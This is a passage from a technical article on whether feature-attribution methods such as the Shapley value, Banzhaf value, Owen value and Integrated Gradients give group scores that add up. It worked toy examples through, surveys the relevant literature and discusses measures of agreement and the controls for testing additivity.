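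In $6x_1x_2$, $x_3$ is a null player, so that combined score belongs entirely to $x_2$, and in $6x_1x_3$ it belongs entirely to $x_3$ for the same reason. By efficiency, $x_1$ gets the rest, so its score is the same in both products. The same argument shows that each of the other inputs also has the same score in both two-way products that contain it. Any two of these scores must sum to 6, so each is 3. In the three-way product, $x_2$ and $x_3$ then have a combined score of 3, and the contradiction follows as before.

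Colluding players both stay in the game, whereas a merged group replaces its members. Kępczyński and Skibski discuss a property called Null Player Out, which means that deleting a null player leaves everyone else's score unchanged. After a proxy agreement, the player who hands over control no longer affects anything and is therefore a null player. Deleting that player produces the merged game, and under Null Player Out the remaining scores stay the same. According to Kępczyński and Skibski, all standard values have this property, including the Shapley and Banzhaf values.

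### Scores that ignore the model, or depend on an order

Without the null player property, the only linear rules that are both efficient and collusion neutral are those that split the total output according to weights chosen beforehand, as van den Brink (2009) showed in *Efficiency and Collusion Neutrality of Solutions for Cooperative TU-Games*. With equal weights, each input of the toy model gets $2.5/3$, or about 0.83, however the model uses it. These scores add up as long as a merged group keeps the combined weight of its members, but they don't show what each input contributes, because two models with the same total output get the same scores.

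Restricting which groups may merge can also avoid the impossibility. Cho and Ju draw a network over the players and let only connected groups merge. The impossibility remains if the network contains a cycle, but if it is a tree, certain rules have all three properties. The simplest tree is a line, which would suit the words of a sentence. A method can then add the words from left to right and credit each with the change it causes in the model's output. For the toy model in the order $x_1, x_2, x_3$, the scores are $-3.5$, 0 and 6. Merging the first two inputs gives $-3.5$ and merging the last two gives 6, so each neighbouring pair's score equals the sum of its members' scores.

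However, the scores depend on whether the features are read from left to right or from right to left. Although $x_2$ and $x_3$ play identical roles in the model, reading from left to right gives one a score of 0 and the other 6. Reading from right to left gives $x_1$ a score of 2.5 and the others 0. The scheme does not work for images, because four neighbouring pixels in a square form a cycle.

### The Banzhaf value works for pairs

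If we give up efficiency instead, the equations at the start of this section have a solution in which each input gets 1.5, its Banzhaf value in that product. Casajus and Takeng (2024) recount in *Second-order productivity, second-order payoffs, and the Banzhaf value* that Lehrer introduced the pairwise condition in 1988, calling it 2-efficiency, and proved that only the Banzhaf value satisfies both this condition and the usual equal split of the interaction between two players.

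Casajus (2010), in *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value*, showed that an even weaker condition, the dummy player property, is enough. This property says that an input that always adds the same amount should get that amount as its score. Any rule that depends only on the value function, satisfies the dummy player property and passes the test for all pairs is therefore the Banzhaf value.

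In the full toy model, the Banzhaf scores are $-2$, 1.5 and 1.5. The pair $\{x_1, x_2\}$ has a sum score of $-0.5$. When merged into one feature, the pair changes the output by $-3.5$ without $x_3$ and by 2.5 with it, so its merged score is the average, which is also $-0.5$. The pair $\{x_2, x_3\}$ has a sum score of 3 and a merged score of $(0 + 6)/2 = 3$.

For all three inputs together, the Banzhaf value still fails, because the scores sum to 1 while the output is 2.5. Merging the inputs in two steps, first $x_1$ with $x_2$ and then the pair with $x_3$, does not preserve the original sum. The first step raises the score of $x_3$ from 1.5 to 3, so the total becomes $-0.5 + 3 = 2.5$. The second step preserves this new total.

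The Banzhaf gap widens quickly as an interaction includes more of the group's members. Suppose an interaction has $a$ members in the group and $b$ outside. The Banzhaf sum score contains $a/2^{a+b-1}$ of it and the merged score contains $1/2^b$, so the ratio of the first to the second is $a/2^{a-1}$. This ratio is 1 for two members, three quarters for three, one half for four and about 2% for ten. Unlike the Shapley gap, the Banzhaf gap can appear even when the interaction lies wholly inside the group. The sum score can also have the opposite sign from the merged score. If the 6 in the toy model were a 4, the three Banzhaf scores would sum to $-0.5$, while the merged unit would get the actual output, 0.5.

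The Banzhaf value would score perfectly on every model in a test that uses only pairs of features. That result is irrelevant for image patches, where groups contain hundreds of pixels.

### Requiring only an inequality

Lehrer also considered a one-sided axiom, which requires only that the merged score be at least the sum score. Casajus proved that this axiom implies equality for any rule that satisfies Shapley's additivity axiom. Such a rule reverses the sign of every score when the value function changes sign. If the merged score is at least the sum for $-v$, it is therefore at most the sum for $v$. The axiom applies to both $v$ and $-v$, so the merged score must equal the sum.

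The same argument applies to the opposite requirement, the contraction property, under which a merged group's score may not exceed the sum of its members' separate scores. The Shapley value satisfies this for $6x_1x_2x_3$, where two features' scores sum to 4 and their merged score is 3, but violates it for $-6x_1x_2x_3$, where the sum is $-4$ and the merged score is $-3$.

Non-additive rules can satisfy the contraction property without equality. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) applies one such rule, the Responsibility Index, to models with yes-or-no outputs. The index uses the minimal sets of inputs that guarantee the output whatever values the other inputs take. An input's score is 1 divided by the size of the smallest such set that contains it.

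In one of their examples, a bank approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and wants it for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. For an applicant who meets all of these conditions, credit score and bank balance each guarantee approval alone, so each gets an attribution of 1. Age and purpose guarantee approval only together, so each gets one half. When age and purpose are merged into one feature, it gets 1, which equals the sum of their separate attributions. Merging credit score and balance also gives 1, but their separate attributions sum to 2.

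In general, a merged group's score never exceeds the sum of its members' scores. If the smallest guaranteeing set for the merged group includes $b$ inputs from outside, the merged score is $1/(b+1)$. Before merging, those $b$ inputs and some $a$ members of the group form a guaranteeing set, so the members' scores sum to at least $a/(a+b)$, which is never smaller than $1/(b+1)$. Responsibility scores measure how directly an input secures the output. Their drawback is that they are never negative, so they cannot show that an input counted against the output.

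### The Owen value and groups chosen in advance

The Owen value keeps efficiency and the null player property but requires the groups to be specified in advance. It applies the Shapley value twice, first to divide the output among the groups and then to divide each group's share among its members. By design, the members' scores sum to the group's score when the groups are the players.

Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, write out the formula for three inputs when the first two form a group. The score of $x_1$ is the plain average of its four possible changes, which in the toy model are $-3.5$, $-3.5$, $-3.5$ and 2.5. It gets $-2$. The changes for $x_2$ are 0, 0, 0 and 6, so it gets 1.5. Their sum is $-0.5$, the merged score of the pair. Other groupings give other scores:

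| Groups chosen in advance | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input alone | −1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_3\}$ | −2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| $\{x_1, x_3\}$ and $\{x_2\}$ | −2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| $\{x_2, x_3\}$ and $\{x_1\}$ | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Each row sums to 2.5, and in each row the chosen pair adds up. But the score of $x_2$ is 1.5, 2 or 3 depending on which pair the user chose before looking at the model. In the second row, $x_2$ gets half as much as $x_3$, although the two are interchangeable. This violates symmetry, which Naudot and colleagues list as the one classical property that the Owen value lacks.

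The guarantee also does not cover groups that the user did not choose. Under the grouping in the second row, the scores of $x_1$ and $x_3$ sum to 1, but their merged score, with $x_2$ as the only other unit, is $-0.5$. The Owen value therefore suits a user who has one natural grouping, such as several columns that encode a single category, and intends to keep it.

Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, call the guarantee for the chosen groups the quotient game property. They study it for a wider family of two-step rules. They show that if the groups are statistically independent of each other, marginal and conditional masking give the same group scores, and summing the members' scores gives the same result as treating the groups as players. The two-step form also keeps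 much of the reduction in computation from grouping, while still giving each input its own score.

### Why Integrated Gradients always passes

Integrated Gradients has efficiency and gives zero to inputs that do nothing, and it also adds up for every group. To score a group $G$ as one input, let a single dial $t$ move all its members together, from their baseline values at $t = 0$ to their actual values at $t = 1$. By the chain rule, the effect of turning the dial is the sum of the effects of moving the members:

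$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial t} = \sum_{i \in G} (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrating both sides along the straight line from the baseline to the input gives the merged score on the left and the sum score on the right, so the two are equal for any model that has gradients along the line. In the toy model, replacing $x_1$ and $x_2$ with a single dial $t$ turns the formula into $-3.5t + 6t^2x_3$. Its rate of change with respect to $t$ along the line is $-3.5 + 12\alpha^2$, which integrates to $-3.5 + 4 = 0.5$, the sum of the two features' separate scores, $-1.5$ and $2$.

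The Shapley value gives the same three individual scores but a merged score of $-0.5$ for this pair. So a user can't tell from the individual scores which method passes the test, because the test depends on how each method scores the merged inputs.

The theorem does not rule out Integrated Gradients, because the method uses more than the value function. When the dial can only be fully on or fully off, $t^2$ equals $t$, so the merged pair and $x_3$ are interchangeable and the Shapley value gives each of them 3 of the 6. Integrated Gradients also evaluates the model at the points in between, where the square makes the output respond more strongly to the pair than to $x_3$, so the pair gets 4 and $x_3$ gets 2, as before the merge.

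Giving a merged unit as many shares as it has members would close the Shapley value's gap on the three-way product but create one in pairwise models, which had none. The pair would get two thirds of the three-way product, which equals its sum score. But it would also get two thirds of any interaction between $x_1$ and $x_3$ alone, and the sum score contains only half of that interaction.

A much simpler method shows how little a pass proves. Gradient times input takes the gradient at the actual input only and multiplies it by the input's distance from its baseline. In the toy model this gives 2.5, 6 and 6, the same scores as occlusion:

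| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum score of $\{x_1, x_2\}$ | Merged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | −1.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | −1.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Occlusion | 2.5 | 6 | 6 | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| Gradient times input | 2.5 | 6 | 6 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Gradient times input passes the test for every group because the chain rule holds at each point. For all three inputs together, its sum score and merged score are both 14.5, although the output is only 2.5 above the baseline. Occlusion gives the same individual scores but fails the test for this pair. However, its merged score of 2.5 is exactly how much the output drops when both inputs are removed.

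The route from the baseline to the input doesn't matter for the test either. Suppose the inputs move one after another, first $x_1$, then $x_2$, then $x_3$. Their scores are then $-3.5$, 0 and 6, as in the left-to-right rule for sentences. If a merged group follows the same route as its members did, its score is again the sum of theirs. $x_2$ scores 0 on this route and 2 when all the inputs move at once, yet both routes pass for every group in every model. Passing therefore doesn't show which route describes the model better, or whether either describes it well.

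If a test on Integrated Gradients shows a gap, it is probably caused by the test itself. The merged run may have used a different baseline, path or set of points for approximating the integral. A coarse approximation alone would not produce a gap, provided both runs evaluate the gradient at the same points.

### Other axioms for group scores

Users might want group scores to have properties besides adding up. Chen and colleagues propose several, drawn from credit scoring, and compare three ways of scoring a group: summing Shapley values, summing Integrated Gradients, and computing Shapley values with the groups as players.

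Some of their axioms concern recoding. A lender can record late payments as a count of short delays and a count of long ones, or as a total and a count of long ones. Both codings contain the same information, so the group of late-payment inputs should get the same score. In an example with 40 long delays and no short ones, the summed Shapley values give the group about $1/2$ under the first coding and $2/3$ under the second. Under the first, the count of short delays is zero and gets no credit, while under the second, either input alone is large enough to determine the prediction.

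Integrated Gradients gives the same total under both codings, because its straight-line path stays straight when inputs are added or subtracted. The total changes when the recoding uses a ratio. In a bankruptcy model, replacing retained earnings with their ratio to total assets lowers the group's Integrated Gradients total from 0.58 to 0.49, and its summed Shapley values from 0.66 to 0.50. Treating the groups as players avoids both problems, because the calculation only switches whole groups on or off.

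Other axioms concern risk. If a borrower's record gets worse, the score of the late-payment group should not fall:

| Property of the group's score | Summed Shapley values | Summed Integrated Gradients | Groups as players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged by adding or subtracting inputs within the group | no | yes | yes |
| Unchanged by using ratios within the group | no | no | yes |
| Never falls when a risk factor in the group rises | no | no | yes |
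| Never falls when a mild risk turns into a severe one | no | no | yes |

For the third property, Chen and colleagues use a model with two risk factors and one protective factor. Raising the first risk factor from 2 to 4 lowers the group's Integrated Gradients total from 2.0 to 1.5 and its summed Shapley values from 1.33 to 1.16, and they call both results absurd. The score computed with groups as players stays at 1.

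That verdict is a little harsh, because the predicted risk is already close to 1 in both cases and can hardly rise. After another late payment, the protective factor lowers the prediction less, so its Integrated Gradients score moves from $-1$ to $-0.5$. The scores of all the factors must still sum to about 1, so the risk factors' total has to fall. Still, a borrower who compares the two explanations would conclude that late payments mattered less after another one.

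Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a model trained on a public credit dataset. They changed one applicant's record so that a payment was 60 days late instead of 30. The late-payment group's total fell under both summed methods but not under the Owen value. They recommend the Owen value when the inputs have a natural grouping.

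## Measuring agreement: sign agreement, agreement ratios and correlation

The gap formulas require a model's interaction effects, and a large model has far too many to compute. We can instead compute the sum score and the merged score for a number of groups and compare them. Comparing many groups requires a summary measure, and different measures can lead to opposite conclusions. For the three pairs in the toy model, the sum scores and merged scores have a correlation of exactly 1, but their signs agree for only one pair.

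### The test procedure

Both runs of the method must share the same model, input, masking rule and settings. They must also explain the same output, which is easy to overlook with a classifier because its output can be a probability $p$ or the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which Zheng and colleagues use. Suppose the log-odds are $-2$ when everything is masked and each of three inputs adds 2. The model is additive on that scale, so any pair's Shapley sum score and merged score are both 4. On the probability scale, the sum score is 0.575 and the merged score is 0.622, because the probability flattens out near 1, which creates a three-way interaction.

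The next step is to choose the groups. A model with $n$ inputs has $2^n - n - 2$ groups, leaving out the empty set, the single inputs and the full set, so a test of a large model has to sample. Meaningful groups, such as words, image regions or the columns of one category, matter most to users because people will add up the scores within them. Testing random groups shows how often the method fails in general. Tossing a coin for each input produces mostly medium-sized groups. With 20 inputs, 88% have between 7 and 13 members. Drawing the size first and then the members covers small and large groups as well.

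Testing whether the model treats a meaningful group differently from an arbitrary one requires random groups of the same size. Otherwise, a difference in the gap may come from size alone, because large groups are more prone to gaps. For an image patch, a fair comparison is a patch of the same shape elsewhere in the image, because scattered single pixels would differ in shape as well as content.

The method then runs once with all inputs separate, which gives every sum score, and once more for each group, with only that group merged. Zheng and colleagues instead compare a fine partition of the inputs with a coarse one. This takes only one extra run because it merges all the groups of the coarse partition at once. However, a group's score can change when the other groups are merged too, so a test should use one design throughout and state which.

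The scores should be signed and belong to a single prediction. Many programs instead report an input's importance as the average size of its contributions over a dataset, ignoring signs. With these averages, even a model that is additive by design can fail the test. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) gives an example in which two correlated features push the prediction in nearly opposite directions, so each has a sizeable importance but their importance as a group is almost zero.

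For each of the $K$ groups, the procedure yields a sum score $s_k$, a merged score $m_k$ and a gap $d_k = s_k - m_k$. For the toy pairs under the Shapley value, $s = (0.5, 0.5, 4)$ and $m = (-0.5, -0.5, 3)$, so every gap is 1.

### Sign agreement

Sign agreement is the share of groups whose two scores have the same sign. The definition needs a rule for scores at or near zero. In the additive model $3x_1 - 3x_2$, the pair's scores are both 0, but a computer may return a tiny positive number for one and a tiny negative number for the other. One remedy is to set a threshold $\varepsilon$ and count only the groups whose scores both exceed it in size:

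$$\text{sign agreement} = \frac{\#\{k \in C : s_k m_k > 0\}}{\#C}, \qquad C = \{k : |s_k| > \varepsilon \text{ and } |m_k| > \varepsilon\}.$$

The tester should also report how many groups fall outside $C$. The threshold $\varepsilon$ can hide real reversals, so the tester should fix it before looking at the scores. In the toy model, the sign agreement stays at one third with $\varepsilon = 0.025$, which is 1% of the prediction. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the two pairs that change sign are excluded and the sign agreement rises to 1.

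Published measures of this kind compare two attribution methods on the same inputs, and they treat zeros differently. Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, define a sign match ratio for two lists of scores $r$ and $u$ over $M$ inputs:

$$\text{sign match ratio} = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\,\#\{i : \operatorname{sign}(r_i)\operatorname{sign}(u_i) = -1\}, \qquad \operatorname{sign}(0) = 0.$$

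Only opposite signs count as a mismatch, so a zero matches any score. Idé and Abe point out that this favours methods that give many inputs a score of zero, and that a list of all zeros would match any other list perfectly.

The best-known measure comes from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* by Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), who interviewed 25 data scientists about when two explanations of the same prediction disagree. Nineteen named a mismatch in sign, 21 a difference in which features rank highest, and 18 a difference in the order of the top features. Twenty-four said that values from different methods are not directly comparable. In a test of group additivity, both scores come from the same method and have the same unit, so their sizes can be compared as well, unless one accepts the objection of Naudot and colleagues that merging creates a new game.

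From these interviews, Krishna and colleagues derived six metrics. They carry over to groups if the groups take the place of the features, and the sum scores and merged scores take the place of the two explanations. Take five groups with these scores:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum score | 6 | −5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Merged score | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Four of the metrics use only the $k$ scores with the largest absolute values in each list. With $k = 4$, the top groups are A, B, C and D by sum score and A, B, E and C by merged score.

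| Metric | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | groups in both top lists, divided by $k$ | 0.75 |
| Rank agreement | those that also have the same rank | 0.5 |
| Sign agreement | those in both lists that have the same sign | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement | those with the same rank and the same sign | 0.25 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation of the ranks, all groups | 0.7 |
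| Pairwise rank agreement | pairs of groups in the same order, all groups | 0.8 |

Their sign agreement is 0.5, although four of the five groups have matching signs. Group B changes sign, and another group appears in only one of the two top-four lists. The metric therefore mixes changes of sign with changes of rank. When Krishna and colleagues compared two methods on photographs, feature agreement was 0.95 and sign agreement 0.92. About 97% of the features that both methods ranked highly thus had the same sign, and most of the shortfall in sign agreement came from features that only one method ranked highly. For group additivity, counting matching signs over all tested groups and studying rankings separately is better.

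The cut-off $k$ also matters. In the toy model, the largest pair by either score is $\{x_2, x_3\}$, whose signs agree, so the metric is 1 for $k = 1$ and one third for $k = 3$. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, found the same pattern in SHAP explanations of two models that predict whether a child will return to hospital. Sign agreement was 0.97 for the leading feature, 0.75 for the top five and 0.41 over all features. Two unrelated lists with as many positive scores as negative ones would agree about half the time. The 0.41 may be lower partly because some features score zero in only one of the models, which counts as a mismatch under the definition of Krishna and colleagues.

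### The normalised gap and agreement ratios

Sign agreement gives no information about size. A gap of 1 is large for a group that scores 0.5 and small for one that scores 400, so it makes sense to divide the gap by the larger of the two scores:

$$g_k = \frac{|s_k - m_k|}{\max(|s_k|, |m_k|)}.$$

The normalised gap $g_k$ is 0 if both scores are zero. It lies between 0 and 2, and it exceeds 1 exactly when the two scores have opposite signs. The toy pairs have normalised gaps of 2, 2 and 0.25.

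An agreement ratio can then be the share of groups whose normalised gap is within a stated tolerance $\tau$:

$$\text{agreement ratio}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{k : g_k \le \tau\}}{K}.$$

With any tolerance below 1, a group that changes sign counts as a failure. For the toy pairs, the ratio is 0 for tolerances below 0.25, then rises to one third, and reaches 1 only at a tolerance of 2.

Another option is to divide every gap by the whole prediction, $|v(N)|$. Each toy pair then has a gap of $1/2.5$, or 40%, and the agreement ratio jumps from 0 to 1 at that tolerance. This version avoids huge normalised gaps for groups whose scores are almost zero, and suits a user who cares about the share of the prediction that is reassigned. It fails when the positive and negative effects in a prediction nearly cancel, because $v(N)$ is then close to zero.

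"Agreement ratio" has no settled meaning in research on attribution, and the formula above is only one reasonable choice. Its closest relative comes from the statistics of measurement, where a common question is whether a new instrument can replace an old one. Vallejos (2026), in *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables*, describes the probability of agreement, which Stevens and Anderson-Cook introduced in 2017. It is the probability that two measurements of the same thing differ by at most $c$:

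$$\psi_c = P(|D| \le c).$$

In medicine, $c$ is the largest difference acceptable in practice. Stevens and Anderson-Cook suggest treating two instruments as interchangeable if $\psi_c$ is at least 0.95. The result depends on $c$, and there is no general rule for choosing it, so Vallejos recommends plotting the probability for a range of values of $c$. The same advice suits agreement ratios, because a curve over tolerances from 0 to 1 takes no more computation than a single figure and lets readers apply their own tolerance.

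Ratios in this field are easy to confuse. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) uses the term "attribution mass ratio" for two different quantities and warns against comparing them. One divides the total size of the scores in one region of an image by the total in two regions. The other splits the image by brightness into a plant's core, its boundary and the background. Only the first has a known correct answer. Zheng and colleagues use other ratios, which concern whether a group forms a faithful unit. Readers can therefore interpret a figure such as "an agreement ratio of 0.8" only if they know how it was calculated.

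### Correlation, slope and concordance

Pearson correlation measures how closely the points $(s_k, m_k)$ follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k (s_k - \bar s)(m_k - \bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (s_k - \bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (m_k - \bar m)^2}}.$$

Spearman correlation applies the Pearson formula to ranks, so it measures only how closely the two lists agree in order. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, used both correlations to train neural networks whose explanations agree across methods. They chose correlation because different methods give scores on different scales, which a direct measure of distance would penalise. Ignoring differences in scale is a drawback when testing group additivity, which requires the scores to be equal.

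A test of group additivity that uses rank correlation should rank the signed scores, and give tied groups the average of the ranks they share. Schwarzschild and colleagues, like Krishna and colleagues, rank scores by size and ignore the sign, which can hide conflicting signs. In one of their examples, two explanations have a Spearman correlation of 1.00 and a Pearson correlation of $-0.83$, because the sizes are in the same order while the signs conflict. Idé and Abe compared their own method with LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a prediction, on unusual cases in a real dataset of California house prices. The rank correlation of the sizes was 0.93, but only 48% of the signs matched. For the five groups A to E, ranking by size gives a correlation of 0.7, and ranking the signed scores gives 0.1.

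Even with signs included, correlation is the wrong tool for showing that two numbers are equal. *A Critical Review of Ultra-Short-Term Heart Rate Variability Norms Research* explains this with two heart-rate monitors, one of which always reads 10 beats per minute too high. Their readings have a correlation of 1 and are never equal. The toy pairs behave in the same way, since every merged score is exactly 1 below the sum score. (With only two distinct points among the three pairs, the correlation could hardly be anything else.)

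Fitting a line $m = \alpha + \beta s$ recovers part of what correlation misses. The slope is

$$\beta = r\,\frac{S_m}{S_s},$$

where $S_s$ and $S_m$ are the standard deviations of the two lists. If the method is additive, the slope is 1 and the intercept $\alpha$ is 0. *Mass Spectrometry-Based Evaluation of the Bland–Altman Approach* proposes to judge two laboratory methods by whether $r$ and the slope are both close to 1, and adds that a regression can still miss important differences. The toy pairs are a case in point. Both numbers are exactly 1, and only the intercept of $-1$ gives away the reversed signs.

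The concordance correlation coefficient, which Lin proposed in 1989, combines these checks. It measures how far the points lie from the line $m = s$:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2 S_{sm}}{S_s^2 + S_m^2 + (\bar s - \bar m)^2},$$

where $S_{sm}$ is the covariance. Vallejos notes that it equals the Pearson correlation times a factor of at most 1, which shrinks when the two lists differ in mean or spread. It can reach 1 only if every merged score equals its sum score.

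A second test case shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose a model multiplies three inputs, and its output is 2, 4 and 6 above the baseline for three predictions. Occlusion assigns this full difference to each input and also to each merged pair, so every merged score is half the sum of the two individual scores. The table shows one pair from each prediction.

| | Toy pairs, Shapley value | Product pairs, occlusion |
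|---|---|---|
| Sum scores | 0.5, 0.5, 4 | 4, 8, 12 |
| Merged scores | −0.5, −0.5, 3 | 2, 4, 6 |
| Sign agreement | 1/3 | 1 |
| Pearson and Spearman correlation | 1 | 1 |
| Slope | 1 | 0.5 |
| Intercept | −1 | 0 |
| Concordance correlation | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Median normalised gap | 2 | 0.5 |
| Agreement ratio at 10% tolerance | 0 | 0 |

The product pairs have perfect correlation and perfect sign agreement, although additivity fails for all of them. Concordance detects the failure, but it is twice as high for the toy pairs as for the product pairs, even though two of the three toy pairs change sign. This is because concordance compares the difference in means with the spread of the scores, and the toy scores are widely spread relative to their small offset. A user who cares mainly about direction would rank the product pairs higher.

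A plot can do what no single coefficient does here. Bland and Altman proposed in 1986 to draw each difference $d_k$ against the average of the two measurements, with lines at

$$\bar d \pm 1.96\, S_d,$$

where $S_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. About 95% of the differences should fall between the lines if they follow a normal distribution. For the toy pairs, all points lie at a height of 1. For the product pairs, they climb from 2 to 6 as the scores grow. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives an example in which two raters' scores have a Spearman correlation of about 0.94. The Bland–Altman plot makes it clear that one rater runs high at the low end of the scale and low at the high end, which is hard to see in an ordinary scatter plot.

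### Unequal signs, mixed sizes and extreme scores

Explanations usually concern the class that the model predicted, so positive scores tend to outnumber negative ones. That alone can produce high sign agreement. If a share $p$ of the sum scores and a share $q$ of the merged scores are positive, and the two lists have nothing to do with each other, their signs still agree with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

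With 90% positive scores in both lists, this comes to $0.81 + 0.01$, or 82%. An observed sign agreement of 82% would then be no better than chance. One can correct for this by asking how much of the remaining room the method fills, as Cohen's kappa does for human raters:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}.$$

If the observed figure is 91%, kappa is $0.09/0.18$, or one half. Kappa is undefined when all the scores in both lists are positive, because chance agreement is then 100%. In that case, sign agreement provides no information about how well the two scores match.

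Correlation has a similar weakness when a test mixes groups of very different sizes. Large groups tend to have large sum scores and large merged scores, so the two can correlate across all groups even if they are unrelated among groups of the same size. Suppose half the groups are small, with scores that average 1, and half are large, with scores that average 7. Within each half, the sum scores and merged scores are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 1. The variance between the halves is $3^2 = 9$ and the variance within them is 1, so the correlation over all groups is $9/10$, although it is 0 within either half. *A Nondestructive Indirect Approach to Long-Term Wood Moisture Monitoring* recounts Bland and Altman's general point about measuring instruments, that a high correlation may show only that the samples vary widely. Computing every measure separately for each group size avoids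 this problem.

Correlation can also understate agreement. If all the sum scores lie between 10.0 and 10.2 and the merged scores differ from them at random by up to 0.1, the correlation will be modest even though no gap exceeds about 1%. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of metrics for medical data, lists both a restricted range like this and outliers as causes of misleading correlations. A single group with enormous scores can bring the overall correlation close to 1 even if the other groups' scores agree poorly.

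Including groups that are certain to agree inflates agreement in a cruder way. A single input's merged score always equals its own score, and under any efficient method the group of all inputs agrees too. Adding these four groups to the three pairs in the toy model's test raises sign agreement from one third to five sevenths, even though the method is the same.

### Controls

Small models with known correct results are a useful check on the code before it is run on a real model. An additive model must pass, and a three-way product must fail under the Shapley value. The table gives the sum score and then the merged score of the pair $\{x_1, x_2\}$, with all inputs equal to 1 and all baselines 0.

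| Control model | Shapley | Banzhaf | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| $6x_1x_2$ | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 12, 6 |
| $6x_1x_2x_3$ | 4, 3 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 12, 6 |

A gap in the first row points to a fault in the test, such as a baseline that changed between runs. The additive control needs baseline or marginal masking, since conditional masking can add interactions. In the last row, the pair's normalised gap is exactly 0.25 under the Shapley value, so a tolerance of 25% or more would pass the one model that should fail.

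The full toy model tests the sign measure, and correct code should return a sign agreement of one third for its pairs. The three-way product alone is not enough for this test, because 4 and 3 are both positive.

If the real model has gradients, Integrated Gradients is a useful control because, by construction, its score for a group equals the sum of its scores for the group's members. If Integrated Gradients has a gap of zero and the Shapley value does not, the code for forming groups is probably sound. Methods that estimate their scores from random samples also need a repeat run without merging, to measure how much the scores vary from sampling alone.

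The chance level can be estimated by randomly reassigning the merged scores among the groups, keeping the sum scores fixed, and recomputing the measure, perhaps a thousand times. If the real value lies well outside the range of the shuffled values, the match between the two lists is more than coincidence. For sign agreement, shuffling gives the same chance level as the formula with $p$ and $q$ and needs no further assumptions. In the toy model, all three sum scores are positive but only one merged score is, so every shuffle gives a sign agreement of one third, the same as the real result. The sign agreement for these three pairs therefore reflects only how many scores of each sign there are.

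When groups differ in size, the merged scores should be shuffled only among groups of the same size. In the example with small and large groups, shuffling across all groups gives correlations near 0, so the observed 0.9 looks strong. Shuffling within each size also gives about 0.9, which shows that group size accounts for all of the observed correlation.

To check that training for agreement had not made explanations useless, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features to their data and counted how often at least one of them ranked among the five most important. For LIME on a dataset about electricity prices, this happened in 11.8% of cases without the training and 9.1% with it, compared with more than 98% expected from random rankings. Random inputs can also provide a baseline for group scores. A group made up entirely of random inputs should have a sum score and a merged score close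 to zero. If the gap between those scores is as large as for real groups, noise may explain both gaps.

However, shuffling only tests whether the merged scores and the sums are related, and additivity requires them to be equal. For the product pairs under occlusion, the merged scores rank in exactly the same order as the sums, and with enough predictions the correlation would be higher than in almost every shuffle, yet each merged score would still be half the sum.

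### What to report

To repeat the test, a reader needs to know the model and the output scale, the number of predictions, the masking rule, the attribution method and its settings, and how the tester chose the groups, including their sizes and whether they overlap. The reader also needs to know whether the method merged one group at a time or a whole partition at once. Many groups from one prediction share the same interactions, so a thousand groups from ten predictions provide much less evidence than a thousand groups from a thousand predictions.

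No single measure is enough to report the results. Sign agreement should come with its rule for zeros, the number of groups that rule excluded and the chance level. An agreement ratio needs its formula and its tolerance or, better, a curve over several tolerances. The mean gap and the median normalised gap show how large the differences are, and the mean gap also shows their direction. Correlation is worth including only alongside the slope and intercept. A study should report all of these separately for each group size, and for meaningful and random groups. A plot of the gaps takes little space and often shows a pattern that the summary figures miss. Publishing the two lists of scores lets others apply a different rule.

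For the toy model, the Shapley values are exact, with a baseline of 0 and a prediction of 2.5. The test merges each of the three pairs in turn. Signs agree for one pair, which equals the chance level, and no group is excluded. One pair is within 25%, and none is within 10%. The mean gap is 1, or 40% of the prediction, and the median normalised gap is 2. The correlation is 1, with a slope of 1 and an intercept of $-1$.

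## Checking sums against the effect of removing a group

The tests so far compare a group's score before and after a merge. Many users want to know something else: how far the output would fall without the group. That is the removal effect,

$$\Delta(G) = v(N) - v(N \setminus G).$$

In the toy model, removing $x_1$ and $x_2$ lowers the output from 2.5 to 0, and removing $x_2$ and $x_3$ lowers it to $-3.5$. Neither of the two Shapley scores for a pair predicts these drops:

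| Pair | Sum score | Merged score | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{x_1, x_2\}$ | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| $\{x_1, x_3\}$ | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| $\{x_2, x_3\}$ | 4 | 3 | 6 |

As under occlusion, the removal effect counts every interaction that has a member in the group in full. The Shapley sum counts only the share $a/(a+b)$, with $a$ members inside the group and $b$ outside. The sum therefore misses the removal effect by

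$$\Delta(G) - \text{sum}(G) = \sum_{T \cap G \neq \emptyset} \frac{b}{a+b}\, I(T).$$

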